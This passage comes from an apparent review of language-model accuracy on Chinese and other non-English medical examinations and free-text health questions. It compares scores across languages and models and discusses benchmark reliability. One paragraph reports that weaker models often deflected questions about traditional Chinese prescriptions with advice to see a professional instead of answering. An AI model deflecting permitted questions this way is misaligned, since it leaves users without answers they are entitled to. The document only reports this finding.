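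The free-text results are too uncertain to establish a gap between Chinese and English. Medical experts graded 45 of the Chinese answers and scored them 0.44 points higher on average than GPT-5.5 did. This difference is larger than the average loss in any of the higher-resource languages, and there was no similar check for English. The losses in Swahili and Zulu are more convincing because they are larger.

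### Does medical training narrow the gap?

Training general models further on medical material has had mixed results. In GlobMed-Bench, MedGemma-27B scored 64.8%, compared with 58.8% for Gemma 3-27B, the general model it is based on. MedGemma scored higher in all 12 languages. Some other medical models scored lower than their general versions, in a few cases by more than 20 points.

Training a model on medical data can also help mainly in English. On *HealMed*, MedGemma-27B scored 6.1 points higher than Gemma 3-27B in English but 0.7 points lower in Chinese, so the gap between the two languages grew from 5.9 to 12.7 points. The larger GlobMed-Bench is better evidence about overall improvement, but the *HealMed* result shows why developers need to check each language separately.

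Training on material in many languages may be more effective. Yang and colleagues trained four small models on GlobMed data in the 12 test languages. For two of them, they added worked reasoning generated by gpt-oss-120B and translated into the same languages. The MedGemma-4B version's average score rose from 42.0% to 57.3%, and the Qwen3-4B version's rose from 43.8% to 62.2%. Both improved in Chinese, but the gains were particularly large in Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu.

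These gains probably overstate how much medicine the models learned. Much of the training data came from the same collections as the test questions, so the models may also have learned the question style and answer format. The average gains also don't separate the effect of training in many languages from the effect of training on more medical material in any language.

### Model size and generation

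Larger models usually have smaller language gaps. Xuan and colleagues compared versions of Qwen3 with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The largest scored 12.6 points higher than the smallest in English and 17.9 points higher on average across all 29 languages, so the gap between English and the average shrank from about 17 points to 12.

Results on the *INCLUDE-2.0* questions whose answers are the same everywhere show the effects of both model size and generation. These questions require no local knowledge, so the difference between a model's scores in the original language and in English is a fairly direct measure of how well it handles other languages. The table gives averages over all the languages, in per cent.

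| | Original language | English | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 37.5 | 53.8 | −16.3 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 56.7 | 66.8 | −10.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.1 | 69.7 | −9.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 64.3 | 71.6 | −7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 64.0 | 68.8 | −4.8 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 49.6 | 58.8 | −9.2 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 65.2 | 69.2 | −4.0 |
| Gemma 4-31B | 70.9 | 72.1 | −1.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 72.1 | 73.2 | −1.1 |
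| GPT-5.5 | 78.7 | 76.0 | +2.7 |

Within each generation of a family, the larger model has the smaller gap. Newer generations also have smaller gaps than older ones at a similar size, but a smaller gap does not always mean better answers in other languages. Gemma 4-31B scored higher than Gemma 3-27B by 5.7 points in the original languages and by 2.9 in English. Qwen3.5-27B has a smaller gap than Qwen3-32B only because its English score is lower.

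Differences in release date probably also explain part of the gap between closed and open models on *HealMed*. The open models date from September 2024 to May 2025, while four of the five closed ones came out between December 2025 and June 2026. A newer open model might well lose less in Chinese than the 8 points the nine open models lost on average.

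## How well do models answer Chinese medical examination questions?

The strongest models now correctly answer about 90% of the written questions in the Chinese National Medical Licensing Examination (CNMLE), above the 60% pass mark. Chinese models usually score a few points higher than American ones, but the way researchers run the test can change a score by more than that.

### What the examination tests

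Doctors must pass the CNMLE to practise in China, and more than half a million people take it each year. It has a practical test of clinical skills and a written test, and researchers give models only the written test, which has 600 questions. These are split into four units of 150, and candidates get two and a half hours for each unit. Every question has five options and one correct answer. The first unit covers basic science, preventive medicine and health regulations. The other three cover clinical medicine by body system, including paediatrics and gynaecology.

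*Evaluating the Performance of DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 Versus OpenAI Models* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes the question types in the 2021 exam paper and gives the number of each.

| Type | Content | Questions in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | A single question about medical knowledge | 225 |
| A2 | A patient's case with one question | 206 |
| A3 and A4 | A patient's case with two to four questions | 88 |
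| B1 | Several questions that share one list of options | 81 |

*Comparative performance of DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 on China's National Medical Licensing Examination* (Liao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case question that DeepSeek-R1 answered incorrectly. A man with an overactive thyroid has a sharp drop in his white blood cell count after 20 days on methimazole. The correct next step is radioactive iodine, but DeepSeek-R1 chose to switch him to propylthiouracil, which carries a similar risk.

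According to Tang and colleagues, the official exam papers are not public. Most researchers get the questions and answers from preparation companies, apps or websites, so two studies of the 2021 exam may use slightly different questions or answer keys.

### How scores have risen

In *Performance of large language models in the Chinese National Medical Licensing Examinations*, Zong, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 studies with 51 results for nine models, mostly on this exam. OpenAI's GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, failed in all 24 results that recorded a pass or fail. GPT-4 passed in nine out of ten. The review's clearest comparison of model generations is by Luo and colleagues, who tested three OpenAI models on the 2020 exam in June 2024. GPT-3.5 scored 50.5%, GPT-4 74.7% and GPT-4o 84.2%.

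On the 2024 exam paper, DeepSeek-R1 answered 552 questions correctly (92.0%) and GPT-4o answered 523 (87.2%), according to the original study, *Performance stability despite iteration* (Wang, Qin and Wu, 2026). *Applications of DeepSeek in Medicine* also puts DeepSeek-R1 ahead, but the review swaps the two scores.

In February 2026, Wang, Qin and Wu tested the next generation of models on the same exam paper and on the 2025 one. They turned on each model's reasoning mode and told the models not to search the web.

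| | 2024 paper | 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.0% | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.0% | 94.7% |
| GPT-4o | 87.2% | – |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 89.3% | 89.3% |

Neither company's newer model differed significantly from its older one on the 2024 exam paper. About 90% of the answers were already correct, which left little room for improvement.

On the 2025 paper, DeepSeek-V3.2 got 32 more questions right than ChatGPT-5.2, a significant difference. The unit on the heart, urinary system, bones and hormones accounted for 17 of them. Leaked questions probably don't explain this lead, because the examination took place in August 2025 and DeepSeek-V3.2's stated knowledge cutoff is July 2024, although later tuning could have included newer material. ChatGPT-5.2 has a cutoff of August 2025, so its training data was more likely than DeepSeek's to include the 2024 paper.

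About three quarters of both models' errors on the 2025 paper were knowledge errors, such as missing or outdated facts. Only two of ChatGPT-5.2's 64 errors, and none of DeepSeek-V3.2's 32, came from misreading a question or instruction. Two senior clinicians judged that 38 of ChatGPT-5.2's errors and 15 of DeepSeek-V3.2's could directly affect a patient's safety or treatment. A model can therefore score 90% or more and still make dangerous mistakes.

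Human candidates averaged 452 points out of 600 in 2024, according to Diao, Wu and colleagues (2025) in *Multiple Large Language Models’ Performance on the Chinese Medical Licensing Examination*. The top tenth consistently scored above 510, so DeepSeek-R1's 552 points would put it in that group.

### The same model can score very differently on the same paper

The table shows the lowest and highest scores that different studies report for the same model on a full 600-question paper.

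| | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, 2022 paper | 36.5% | 66.7% |
| GPT-3.5, 2021 paper | 45.8% | 63.7% |
| GPT-4o, 2021 paper | 75.3% | 88.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 2021 paper | 85.5% | 96.0% |

Random variation between runs cannot explain such differences. When Liao and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 the same exam paper three times, it scored 94.0%, 93.3% and 94.0%. The differences more likely come from the model version, the prompt, the source of the questions and the way researchers entered them. For example, Wang, Zhou and colleagues started a new chat for each question or related group of questions, while Liao and colleagues uploaded files of 150 questions at a time. The two teams also used different versions of DeepSeek-R1.

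These differences can reverse a ranking, so scores are much more comparable within a study than between studies. Luo and colleagues reported 88.2% for GPT-4o on the 2021 exam paper, which is higher than the 85.5% Liao and colleagues reported for DeepSeek-R1. But when Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested both models, DeepSeek-R1 scored about 20 points higher than GPT-4o.

The 14 studies reviewed by Zong and colleagues vary in their methods and in how fully they report them. Four did not give the year of the examination, five did not disclose their prompts, and nine did not say whether their data were available. Some tested models on whole examination papers, and others used only 100 or 160 questions. Zong and colleagues rated ten of the studies as high quality, but their checklist mainly measures how fully a study reports its methods, so a high rating does not show that two studies' scores are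 comparable.

The results of Diao and colleagues need particular caution. They tested six models on the papers from 2018 to 2024 and reported GPT-4's average as 77.0% in the abstract but 72.6% in the text. Their scores for the separate units imply an average of 72.0%. DeepSeek averaged 75.8%, slightly below the first GPT-4 figure but above the other two. GPT-3.5 also passed the 2021 and 2022 papers in this study, although it failed both in every study in the review that tested the full papers. All four Chinese models averaged above the pass mark, and Doubao had the lowest average of the four at 68.9%.

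### Seven models on the 2023 paper

In *Performance of Large Language Models in the Non-English Context*, Yao, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested five Chinese and two American models in 2024. They used the 600 questions from the 2023 paper and 100 new ones that three doctors had written in the same style. The new questions were a check for leakage, because no model could have seen them in training or found them online.

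On the 2023 paper, the scores were:

| Model | Country of developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Baichuan | China | 86.67% |
| GPT-4o | United States | 83.83% |
| ERNIE Bot | China | 80.83% |
| ChatGLM | China | 79.33% |
| Kimi | China | 76.33% |
| Yi-large | China | 69.00% |
| Llama 3-70B | United States | 48.00% |

Baichuan's lead over GPT-4o is small enough to be due to chance. Baichuan got 80 questions wrong and GPT-4o got 97 wrong, including 35 that both missed. That leaves 45 questions that only Baichuan missed and 62 that only GPT-4o missed. McNemar's test on these counts gives a statistic of 2.7 and a p-value of about 0.10.

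On the new questions, Baichuan scored 87% and GPT-4o scored 84%, almost the same as before. Their scores should have fallen if they had only memorised the 2023 paper, so large-scale memorisation is unlikely. Some leakage is still possible, because Llama's score rose from 48% to 74% and Kimi's from 76% to 85%, which suggests that the new questions were easier. A model that had memorised part of the 2023 paper could therefore have scored the same on both sets.

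Llama's 48% probably understates its medical knowledge. Its score improved markedly when the prompt included three example questions. Unlike the other six models, it also did worse on simple questions than on complex ones. Yao and colleagues suspect it had trouble understanding the Chinese.

### Do the same questions get better answers in English?

Several studies also tested OpenAI models on English translations of CNMLE questions. The first three rows of the table come from studies in the review.

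| Model and study | Questions | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 100 | 56.0% | 76.0% |
| GPT-4, same study | 100 | 84.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4, another study | 160 | 81.3% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o, Tang and colleagues | 198 | 81.3% | 85.9% |
| GPT-4o, Wang, Zhou and colleagues | 600 | 75.3% | 83.5% |
| GPT-4o, Yao and colleagues | 600 or 100 | 83.8% or 84.0% | 81.0% |

Yao and colleagues do not make clear whether GPT-4o scored 81.00% in English on the 2023 paper or on the new questions. Both are possible, because 486 correct answers out of 600 and 81 out of 100 give the same percentage. They attribute the small drop to translation errors.

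The other five comparisons favour English. In the largest, by Wang, Zhou and colleagues, GPT-4o scored 83.5% in English and 75.3% in Chinese, a significant difference of 8.2 points. But the Chinese score is unusually low. Luo and colleagues measured 88.2% for GPT-4o on the same examination paper in Chinese, which is higher than even the English score from Wang, Zhou and colleagues. Some of the apparent language gap in their study may therefore come from whatever lowered its Chinese score.

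The study by Tang and colleagues is the only one of these that tested Chinese models in both languages. It found no significant language effect (P = 0.56), but the test had little power because its sample was only six models. The test calculated the gap between each model's average scores in the two languages, then compared the average gap with how much the gaps varied between models. With six models, the average gap has to be slightly larger than the standard deviation of the gaps to be significant, so an average gap of 4 points would not be significant if the standard deviation were also 4 points. Adding questions would make each model's score more precise but would not increase the sample size.

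The average also combines larger differences for individual question types. GPT-4o scored 8 to 9 points higher in English than in Chinese on plain knowledge questions and questions with shared options, but 4.9 points lower on case questions. Each type had only 60 to 76 questions, so one question changes a score by up to 1.7 points. The study found weak evidence that the effect of language depends on the question type (P = 0.068).

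Together, these studies suggest that OpenAI's older models were a few points worse on the CNMLE in Chinese than in English. None of them tested a model released after mid-2025, and they provide much less evidence about Chinese models.

### Larger collections and newer models

Chinese researchers have built several collections of medical questions that anyone could use as a common standard, including CMB and CMExam (both 2023) and LingLanMedBench (2026), which covers traditional Chinese medicine. However, Zong and colleagues found no shared set of questions or method in the studies they reviewed.

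Comparisons between models can be misleading even when they answer the same questions, if the test settings suit some models better than others. *MedBench v4* (2025), a large test of Chinese medical models, limited every answer to 512 tokens. Some of the models it tested, such as GPT-5 and o4-mini, can generate far more text than that while they reason. If the limit included reasoning, it could have cut them off before they answered.

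*MedBench v5* (2026) reports results for newer models on ten tasks, including planning, using software tools and answering questions about long texts. On average, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 96.3, Kimi-K2.6 scored 96.2, GPT-5.5 scored 94.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 92.4. The five general Chinese models averaged 94.0 and the four general American ones 94.7, so neither group had a clear advantage. Many of the scores are above 95, so a ceiling effect may hide some differences. The tasks test how a model carries out medical work more than whether it knows Chinese medical facts, so they are no substitute for the CNMLE.

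### What does a model's origin reveal about its training data?

Researchers often attribute the higher scores of Chinese models to their larger amount of Chinese training text. The table compares the best Chinese and American model in each of several studies. One of these, *Evaluation of large language models under different training background* (Zhang, Chu and colleagues, 2024), tested GPT-4, ERNIE Bot and a specialised Chinese medical model.

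| Questions and study | Best Chinese model | Best American model | Chinese lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 paper, 494 questions (Wu and colleagues, in the review) | Qwen-72B, 70.2% | GPT-4, 69.2% | 1.0 |
| 2023 paper (Zhang and colleagues) | ERNIE Bot, 61.7% | GPT-4, 65.2% | −3.5 |
| 2023 paper (Yao and colleagues) | Baichuan, 86.7% | GPT-4o, 83.8% | 2.8 |
| 2021 paper (Wang, Zhou and colleagues) | DeepSeek-R1, 96.0% | o3-mini, 75.8% | 20.2 |
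| 198 questions in two languages (Tang and colleagues) | Doubao-1.5-pro, 92.0% | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 88.7% | 3.3 |
| 2024 paper (Wang, Qin and Wu) | DeepSeek-R1, 92.0% | ChatGPT-5.2, 89.3% | 2.7 |
| 2025 paper (Wang, Qin and Wu) | DeepSeek-V3.2, 94.7% | ChatGPT-5.2, 89.3% | 5.3 |

Apart from the unusual result for the 2021 paper, the Chinese models lead by at most about five points. Other differences between models can matter more. In the study by Wu and colleagues, two small Chinese models, Baichuan2-7B (49.4%) and Baichuan2-13B (55.9%), failed a Chinese examination that GPT-4 passed. The scores of the five Chinese models that Yao and colleagues tested spanned almost 18 points.

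Tuning also affects how well a model answers. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the medical model DISC-MedLLM scored only 25.3%, slightly above the 20% expected from guessing, while GPT-4 scored 65.2%. DISC-MedLLM is a Chinese model with 13 billion parameters that its developers tuned for conversations with patients, and in this test it did not explain its answers as instructed. A lack of Chinese training text probably does not explain its low score, since the similar but more general Baichuan2-13B scored more than twice as high on the 2022 exam paper. Its small size and unsuitable tuning are more likely explanations.

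DeepSeek's R1 and V3 allow a more controlled comparison because they share the same pre-training and differ mainly in their later training. Liao and colleagues tested both on 11,400 questions from 2004 to 2022, and R1 scored 91.2% and V3 91.1%. Each model made about 1,000 errors, and both missed 715 of the same questions. R1's extra training in reasoning therefore made almost no difference to its score. This suggests that what a model learns in pre-training largely determines its result on this examination, but it does not show how much of that knowledge came from Chinese text.

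Both models' scores fell from about 93–95% on the oldest papers to 85% on the 2022 paper. Liao and colleagues suggest that the examination now requires more clinical judgement. Older questions have had more time to spread across the web and into training data, which would produce the same decline.

Another clue is that DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, according to Wang, Zhou and colleagues, often refers to the Chinese textbooks on which the examination's answers are based. This does not prove that DeepSeek trained the model on the books themselves, because it could have learned to mention them from preparation websites.

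Comparing subjects gives better evidence. A larger or newer model should do better in most subjects, while extra Chinese medical text should help most with knowledge found mainly in Chinese. In *Large Language Model Evaluation in Traditional Chinese Medicine for Stroke*, DeepSeek-R1 scored 70.1% and GPT-4o 52.6% on 137 questions. DeepSeek-R1 led by 25 points on questions about the principles and methods of treatment. Its overall lead of 17.5 points is much larger than its 4.8-point lead on the 2024 licensing paper.

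This pattern doesn't appear in questions about Chinese regulations and medical ethics, although they should also favour models trained on more Chinese text. In Zhang and colleagues' study, ERNIE Bot did better than GPT-4 on regulations and worse on ethics, and both answered 18 of the 33 questions correctly overall. GPT-4o did best of all seven models on the 28 policy and ethics questions that Yao and colleagues identified. These samples are too small to rule out an advantage for Chinese models on such questions, but they don't suggest that the advantage extends to everything specific to China.

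American models can also do very well on examinations in other languages. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, GPT-5 scored 96.3% on 793 questions from Japan's medical examination, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97.2%. Japanese has about as large a share of the Common Crawl web sample as Chinese, yet the newer ChatGPT-5.2 scored only 89.3% on the Chinese examination papers. The amount of text in each language therefore probably doesn't fully explain the difference in scores. The Chinese examination may be harder for these models, or its answers may depend more on national textbooks and guidelines.

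## When a model fails a Chinese medical question, is the cause language or local knowledge?

When recent large models fail Chinese medical questions, missing local knowledge is a better explanation than weak Chinese, which is probably not the main cause. On a Chinese cancer examination, GPT-5 scored almost the same in English as in Chinese, and well below the best Chinese model in both languages. But missing local knowledge doesn't explain everything researchers have attributed to it.

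### The same cancer questions in two languages

Zhou and colleagues used the examination that Chinese doctors in radiation oncology, the treatment of cancer with radiation, take for promotion from resident to attending physician. The pass mark is 60%. The 562 questions came from public practice material. In November 2025, the researchers asked each model each question once through its ordinary website, in a new chat with web search turned off. One Chinese radiation oncologist who took the same test scored 81.3%.

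| | Chinese | English | Change (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 Max | 86.30% | 83.27% | −3.03 | 0.076 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 85.23% | 80.78% | −4.45 | 0.013 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.56% | 82.21% | −0.35 | 0.923 |
| GPT-5 | 75.09% | 76.16% | +1.07 | 0.655 |

GPT-5 got six more questions right in English than in Chinese, a gain of 1.07 points. In Chinese it trailed Qwen by 63 questions, or 11.2 points, so asking in English removed only about a tenth of the deficit. The p-value implies that GPT-5's result differed between the two languages on about 125 questions, so the 95% confidence interval for the gain is roughly −3 to 5 points. Even a gain of 5 points would close less than half of the deficit.

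Those 125 questions also show how unstable single answers are. GPT-5 got around 65 right only in English and around 60 right only in Chinese, so nearly half of the 140 questions it missed in Chinese were ones it got right in English. Some of that is luck, since the questions have five options and the researchers asked each one only once. But in some cases GPT-5 probably had the knowledge and failed to use it in Chinese. The total score doesn't show this, because GPT-5 missed about as many questions only in English.

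The Chinese version may also be easier for a model to read than most Chinese text, because it uses English abbreviations for tumour stages, drug combinations and types of scan, as Chinese cancer doctors do. A model with weak Chinese might have more trouble with a patient's own description of a symptom.

The Chinese models' average lead over the other two shrank from 6.9 points in Chinese to 2.8 in English. Nearly all of the change came from the Chinese models doing worse in English, where DeepSeek fell behind Gemini. If the lead came only from knowledge that a model can use in any language, it would have stayed the same. The Chinese models may have learned some facts from Chinese text that they recall less reliably in English. Flaws in the translation or leaked Chinese questions would have a similar effect. Zhou and colleagues searched the web for copies of their questions and found none,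 which makes leakage less likely but doesn't rule it out.

### Recall and reasoning

Two senior radiation oncologists sorted the questions into 346 factual questions, such as those about a dose or a guideline clause, and 216 that require reasoning about a patient. A lack of local knowledge should reduce accuracy most on the factual questions.

| Chinese version | Recall of facts | Clinical reasoning |
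|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 Max | 85.3% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.4% | 79.6% |
| GPT-5 | 71.4% | 81.0% |

GPT-5's results fit this prediction. It scored 13.9 points below Qwen on factual questions but only 6.9 points below on reasoning questions. Overall, it got 63 fewer questions right than Qwen, and factual questions account for 48 of that difference.

The study's abstract attributes poor recall of local knowledge to international models in general, but only GPT-5 showed it. Gemini came within a point of Qwen on facts and did worse on reasoning. Gemini is also American, and Google's related Gemma models were trained mostly on English text, so a model evidently doesn't have to be Chinese to learn most of the facts in this examination. GPT-5 also did markedly worse on the 72 questions that share a list of options, so part of its deficit may come from that format.

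### What went wrong in GPT-5's answers?

The researchers then read GPT-5's explanations for its 140 wrong answers in Chinese. They left out 64 answers because the explanation was missing or unclear. Two senior radiation oncologists sorted the remaining 76 and agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.86 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

| Cause of the error | Number | Share of the 76 classified | Share of all 140 |
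|---|---|---|---|
| Followed guidelines that differ from Chinese ones | 33 | 43% | 24% |
| Used foreign statistics | 16 | 21% | 11% |
| Error of fact or logic | 27 | 36% | 19% |
| Not classified | 64 | – | 46% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that 64.5% of the errors came from conflicts between Chinese and international standards. That is 49 of the 76 errors that were classified. Another 64 were not, so the share of all 140 errors could be anywhere between 35% and 81%. The unclassified errors may well differ from the rest, since readers can't tell whether an answer relies on an American guideline if it comes without an explanation.

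The 64.5% also can't be compared with a figure for any other model, because the researchers analysed only GPT-5's errors. They chose GPT-5 because it had the lowest score and the largest gap between recall and reasoning. Qwen made 77 errors in Chinese. If a similar share of those conflicted with Chinese guidelines, guideline questions would be hard for both models and would explain less of the difference between their scores.

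GPT-5 may also have made some of the 49 errors because it did not follow the prompt's instruction to answer by Chinese standards, not because it lacked the knowledge. Asking each question several times would at least have shown which errors it makes consistently.

### Do the guidelines really differ?

Many Chinese cancer doctors follow guidelines from the Chinese Society of Clinical Oncology (CSCO), while American ones usually follow those from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN). The two sets differ on the order of treatments and on which drugs are available. Some cancers, such as nasopharyngeal carcinoma and one type of oesophageal cancer, are also far more common in China, which gave Chinese doctors a reason to write their own guidelines.

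Where Chinese and American guidelines disagree, an answer that is good advice in the United States could be marked wrong in this test because it doesn't match the Chinese answer key. An answer marked wrong therefore wouldn't necessarily harm a patient.

But an answer that disagrees with the key can also be wrong in every country. Zhou and colleagues illustrate a difference in guidelines with a question about the radiation dose after surgery for seminoma, a cancer of the testicle. The answer key gives 20–30 gray (Gy, the unit of radiation dose), which they describe as the Chinese standard for stage I, when the cancer has not spread. GPT-5 answered 40–45 Gy, which they attribute to international protocols.

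European guidance agrees with the Chinese answer key. The European Association of Urology's guideline on testicular cancer (EAU, 2026) gives a dose of 20 Gy for stage I. It reserves radiation for a small group of patients who cannot have chemotherapy, because surgery alone cures most men. The British Royal College of Radiologists' *Radiotherapy dose fractionation* also gives 20 Gy, noting that it works as well as 30 Gy.

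In both documents, higher doses are for stage II, when the cancer has reached lymph nodes in the abdomen, and the maximum is 36 Gy. *Radiotherapy treatment planning for testicular seminoma* gives the same maximum, adding a boost of 10 or 16 Gy to the standard 20. None of the three supports 40–45 Gy for either stage. GPT-5's answer therefore looks like a serious factual error. Following it would roughly double the standard dose of a treatment that already raises the risk of a second cancer later in life.

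The researchers' example of foreign statistics has a different problem, which is that estimates for China also fall below 5%. The question asks what share of all cancers are head and neck tumours. The key gives 5–10%, and GPT-5 answered less than 5%. The *China fact sheet* from IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer agency, puts cancers of the nasopharynx, mouth, larynx and salivary glands together at about 2.5% of new cases in China. *Trends, levels, and projections of Head and Neck Cancer in China* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a higher estimate of 161,190 new cases in 2021 for the first three of these cancers. That is still only about 3% of the roughly five million new cancers a year that IARC's percentages imply.

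GPT-5's answer therefore seems to fit China as well as the United States, even though it relied on American data. The answer key may be based on older figures or a wider definition, such as one that includes thyroid cancer. A candidate who has studied the Chinese textbook will choose 5–10%, so the question still tests local knowledge in a sense, but of the textbook rather than of how common these cancers now are in China.

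Two doubtful examples out of 49 don't overturn the classification, but the researchers presumably chose them because they seemed clear. Finding out how many of the 33 guideline errors reflect a real difference would require comparing each answer with the foreign guidelines.

### Near-perfect scores that fall in English

A larger study with a similar design produced a much more lopsided result. *Benchmarking large language models on a Chinese radiation oncology technology examination-preparation question* (Zhu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used 1,053 questions from a 2025 exercise book for radiotherapy technologists and physicists. Software translated the questions into English, and a senior physicist reviewed the translations.

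| | Chinese | English | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.7% | 62.6% | +5.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.1% | 61.5% | −4.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 98.4% | 66.5% | −31.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 99.8% | 76.9% | −22.9 |

The Chinese scores alone suggest that DeepSeek has far more local knowledge. GPT-5.4 scored lowest on quality assurance (34.4%), which depends on Chinese national standards, and much higher on common tumours (78.3%), which English medical literature covers well.

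The English scores make that explanation less convincing. DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 99.6% in Chinese to 69.5% in English on basic knowledge, which is mostly physics and biology and should vary little between countries. The model's English probably doesn't explain the drop, because earlier DeepSeek models did slightly better in English than in Chinese on translated professional questions. A bad translation should have hurt the OpenAI models too, but GPT-4o improved.

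Memorisation would explain the pattern better. The exercise book was commercially available, the DeepSeek models date from April 2026, and memorising a question in Chinese may not help a model answer it in English. Zhu and colleagues did not test for memorisation, so this is only a suspicion. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also still led GPT-5.4 by 15.4 points in English, so it may well have learned more of the material too.

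Language does seem to have held back the older OpenAI model, GPT-4o. On practical skills, such as positioning a patient for treatment, it scored 38.8% in Chinese and 58.9% in English. The newer GPT-5.4 scored 62.6% in Chinese and 59.4% in English. It no longer did worse in Chinese, but it still got about 40% of the questions wrong in each language.

### Traditional Chinese medicine

Traditional Chinese medicine should show the effect of local knowledge most clearly, because most of its textbooks, guidelines and examinations are in Chinese. In an early comparison, *Language and cultural bias in AI* (January 2024), Zhu, Mou and colleagues gave eight models 140 questions from the licensing examination for practitioners of traditional medicine. The four Chinese models all passed, with an average score of 78.4%, while the four Western models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, all failed, with an average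 of 35.9%.

The researchers asked the questions only in Chinese, so their study alone can't show whether language or missing knowledge caused the failures. But GPT-4 usually passed the ordinary licensing examination, the CNMLE, also in Chinese, so its failure on traditional medicine suggests that it lacked the knowledge. All eight models are now several generations old, so the size of the gap is mainly of historical interest.

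In a later study, *Assessing the adherence of large language models to clinical practice guidelines*, Zhao, Lai and colleagues (2025) randomly picked ten recent Chinese guidelines, on conditions such as gout, dry eye and acute bronchitis. They wrote 150 questions in matching Chinese and English versions. Forty were about which remedy suits a given pattern of symptoms, 80 about particular prescriptions and 30 about theory. Specialists graded the free-text answers against the guidelines from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate), without knowing which model wrote them. The table gives average grades.

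| | Developer's country | English | Chinese | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | 4.27 | 4.50 | 0.23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 4.18 | 4.41 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o | United States | 3.67 | 4.07 | 0.40 |
| ChatGLM-4 | China | 2.87 | 4.02 | 1.15 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | United States | 3.02 | 4.01 | 0.99 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | United States | 2.62 | 3.57 | 0.95 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, with reasoning | United States | 2.67 | 3.39 | 0.72 |
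| Moonshot-v1 | China | 2.42 | 3.21 | 0.79 |

All eight models, including the American ones, did significantly better in Chinese than in English. The language of the question mattered more than the model's origin. Grades averaged 0.68 points higher in Chinese, while the Chinese models led the American ones by only 0.28 points in Chinese and 0.44 in English. On the 40 questions about choosing a remedy, the eight models did not differ significantly in Chinese, although a sample that small could easily miss a real difference.

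The American models had therefore learned a good deal of traditional Chinese medicine, and more of it appeared in their answers when the question was in Chinese, the reverse of the usual language gap. The models probably learned these facts from Chinese text, and many of the concepts have no exact English equivalent. ChatGLM-4 had a large gap, with an average grade for choosing a remedy of 4.05 in Chinese and 2.20 in English. Some of the gap could come from the specialists judging English and Chinese answers differently, because they could see which language they were reading.

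A low grade doesn't always mean that a model lacks the knowledge. In Chinese, the reasoning version of Claude 4 Sonnet averaged 4.53 on theory questions, close to DeepSeek's 4.70, but only 2.90 on questions about particular prescriptions. Zhao and colleagues found that the weaker models often answered such questions by advising the user to see a professional instead of making a specific recommendation.

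A warning did not lower the grade if the model also answered the question. DeepSeek-V3 included a warning in 88% of its Chinese answers and still had the highest average grade. The grades therefore partly measure how each company has tuned its model to handle requests for medical advice. And because answers were graded only on agreement with a Chinese guideline, a high grade doesn't show that a remedy works.

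### Which failures could more Chinese text repair?

More Chinese text would most plausibly help with facts recorded mainly in Chinese, such as CSCO recommendations that differ from foreign ones, or the prescriptions in guidelines for traditional medicine. Takase and Honda's results for Japanese support this. But the added text would have to contain those facts. Another trillion tokens of Chinese news would do little to teach a model a dose that appears in a single guideline, whereas retrieval could supply that guideline directly.

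The error analysis allows a rough estimate of how much GPT-5 could gain from local knowledge. If it had given the Chinese answer to all 49 questions on which it seemed to follow foreign guidelines or statistics, it would have scored 83.8% instead of 75.1%, slightly below DeepSeek. If the same share of the 64 unclassified errors had this cause, correcting those too would raise its score to about 91%. That is well above Qwen's score, which is a reason to doubt that so many of GPT-5's errors come from a lack of Chinese text.

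Some failures need a remedy other than more Chinese training text. The seminoma answer contradicts guidance that is freely available in English, so a shortage of Chinese text is unlikely to have caused it. Where the Chinese and American recommendations differ, the right one depends on where the patient is being treated, and a model that has learned both still needs that information. Whether a model answers a question about a herbal prescription or only gives a warning depends largely on its tuning. On the question about head and neck tumours, training on more Chinese examination material would probably raise a model's score by teaching it a figure that recent Chinese statistics don't support.

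## Are explanations and free-text health answers weaker outside English?

In 2023, GPT-3.5's health answers were less complete in Chinese than in English and more often contradicted expert answers. Evidence of a similar gap in newer models is weak. The best recent evidence comes from French, where several models reasoned about patients slightly less well than in English, even when their diagnoses were about as accurate.

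### How graders rate a free-text answer

A model can choose the right answer to a multiple-choice question without being able to explain it. *QuarkMedBench* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) sorts the points that a good answer should make into three tiers. If a user asks how doctors diagnose a disease, the basic tier is the correct threshold, the next is the current guideline that sets it, and the expert tier is why the guideline uses that threshold. A multiple-choice question about the threshold tests only the basic tier.

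Many recent tests grade free-text answers against a list of criteria for each question. In HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, physicians wrote the criteria and assigned points to each, with negative points for errors and dangerous advice. Each criterion belongs to one of five categories: accuracy, completeness, awareness of the user's context, quality of communication, and following instructions (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, *JHealthBench-L*, 2026). An answer's score is the points it earns divided by the highest possible total.

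Suppose an answer to a question about chest pain earns 5 points for telling the user to call an ambulance, 3 for asking about other symptoms and 2 for using plain language, and loses 4 for recommending a drug that interacts with one the user already takes. An answer that tells the user in plain language to call an ambulance but recommends the drug scores (5 + 2 − 4)/10, or 30%.

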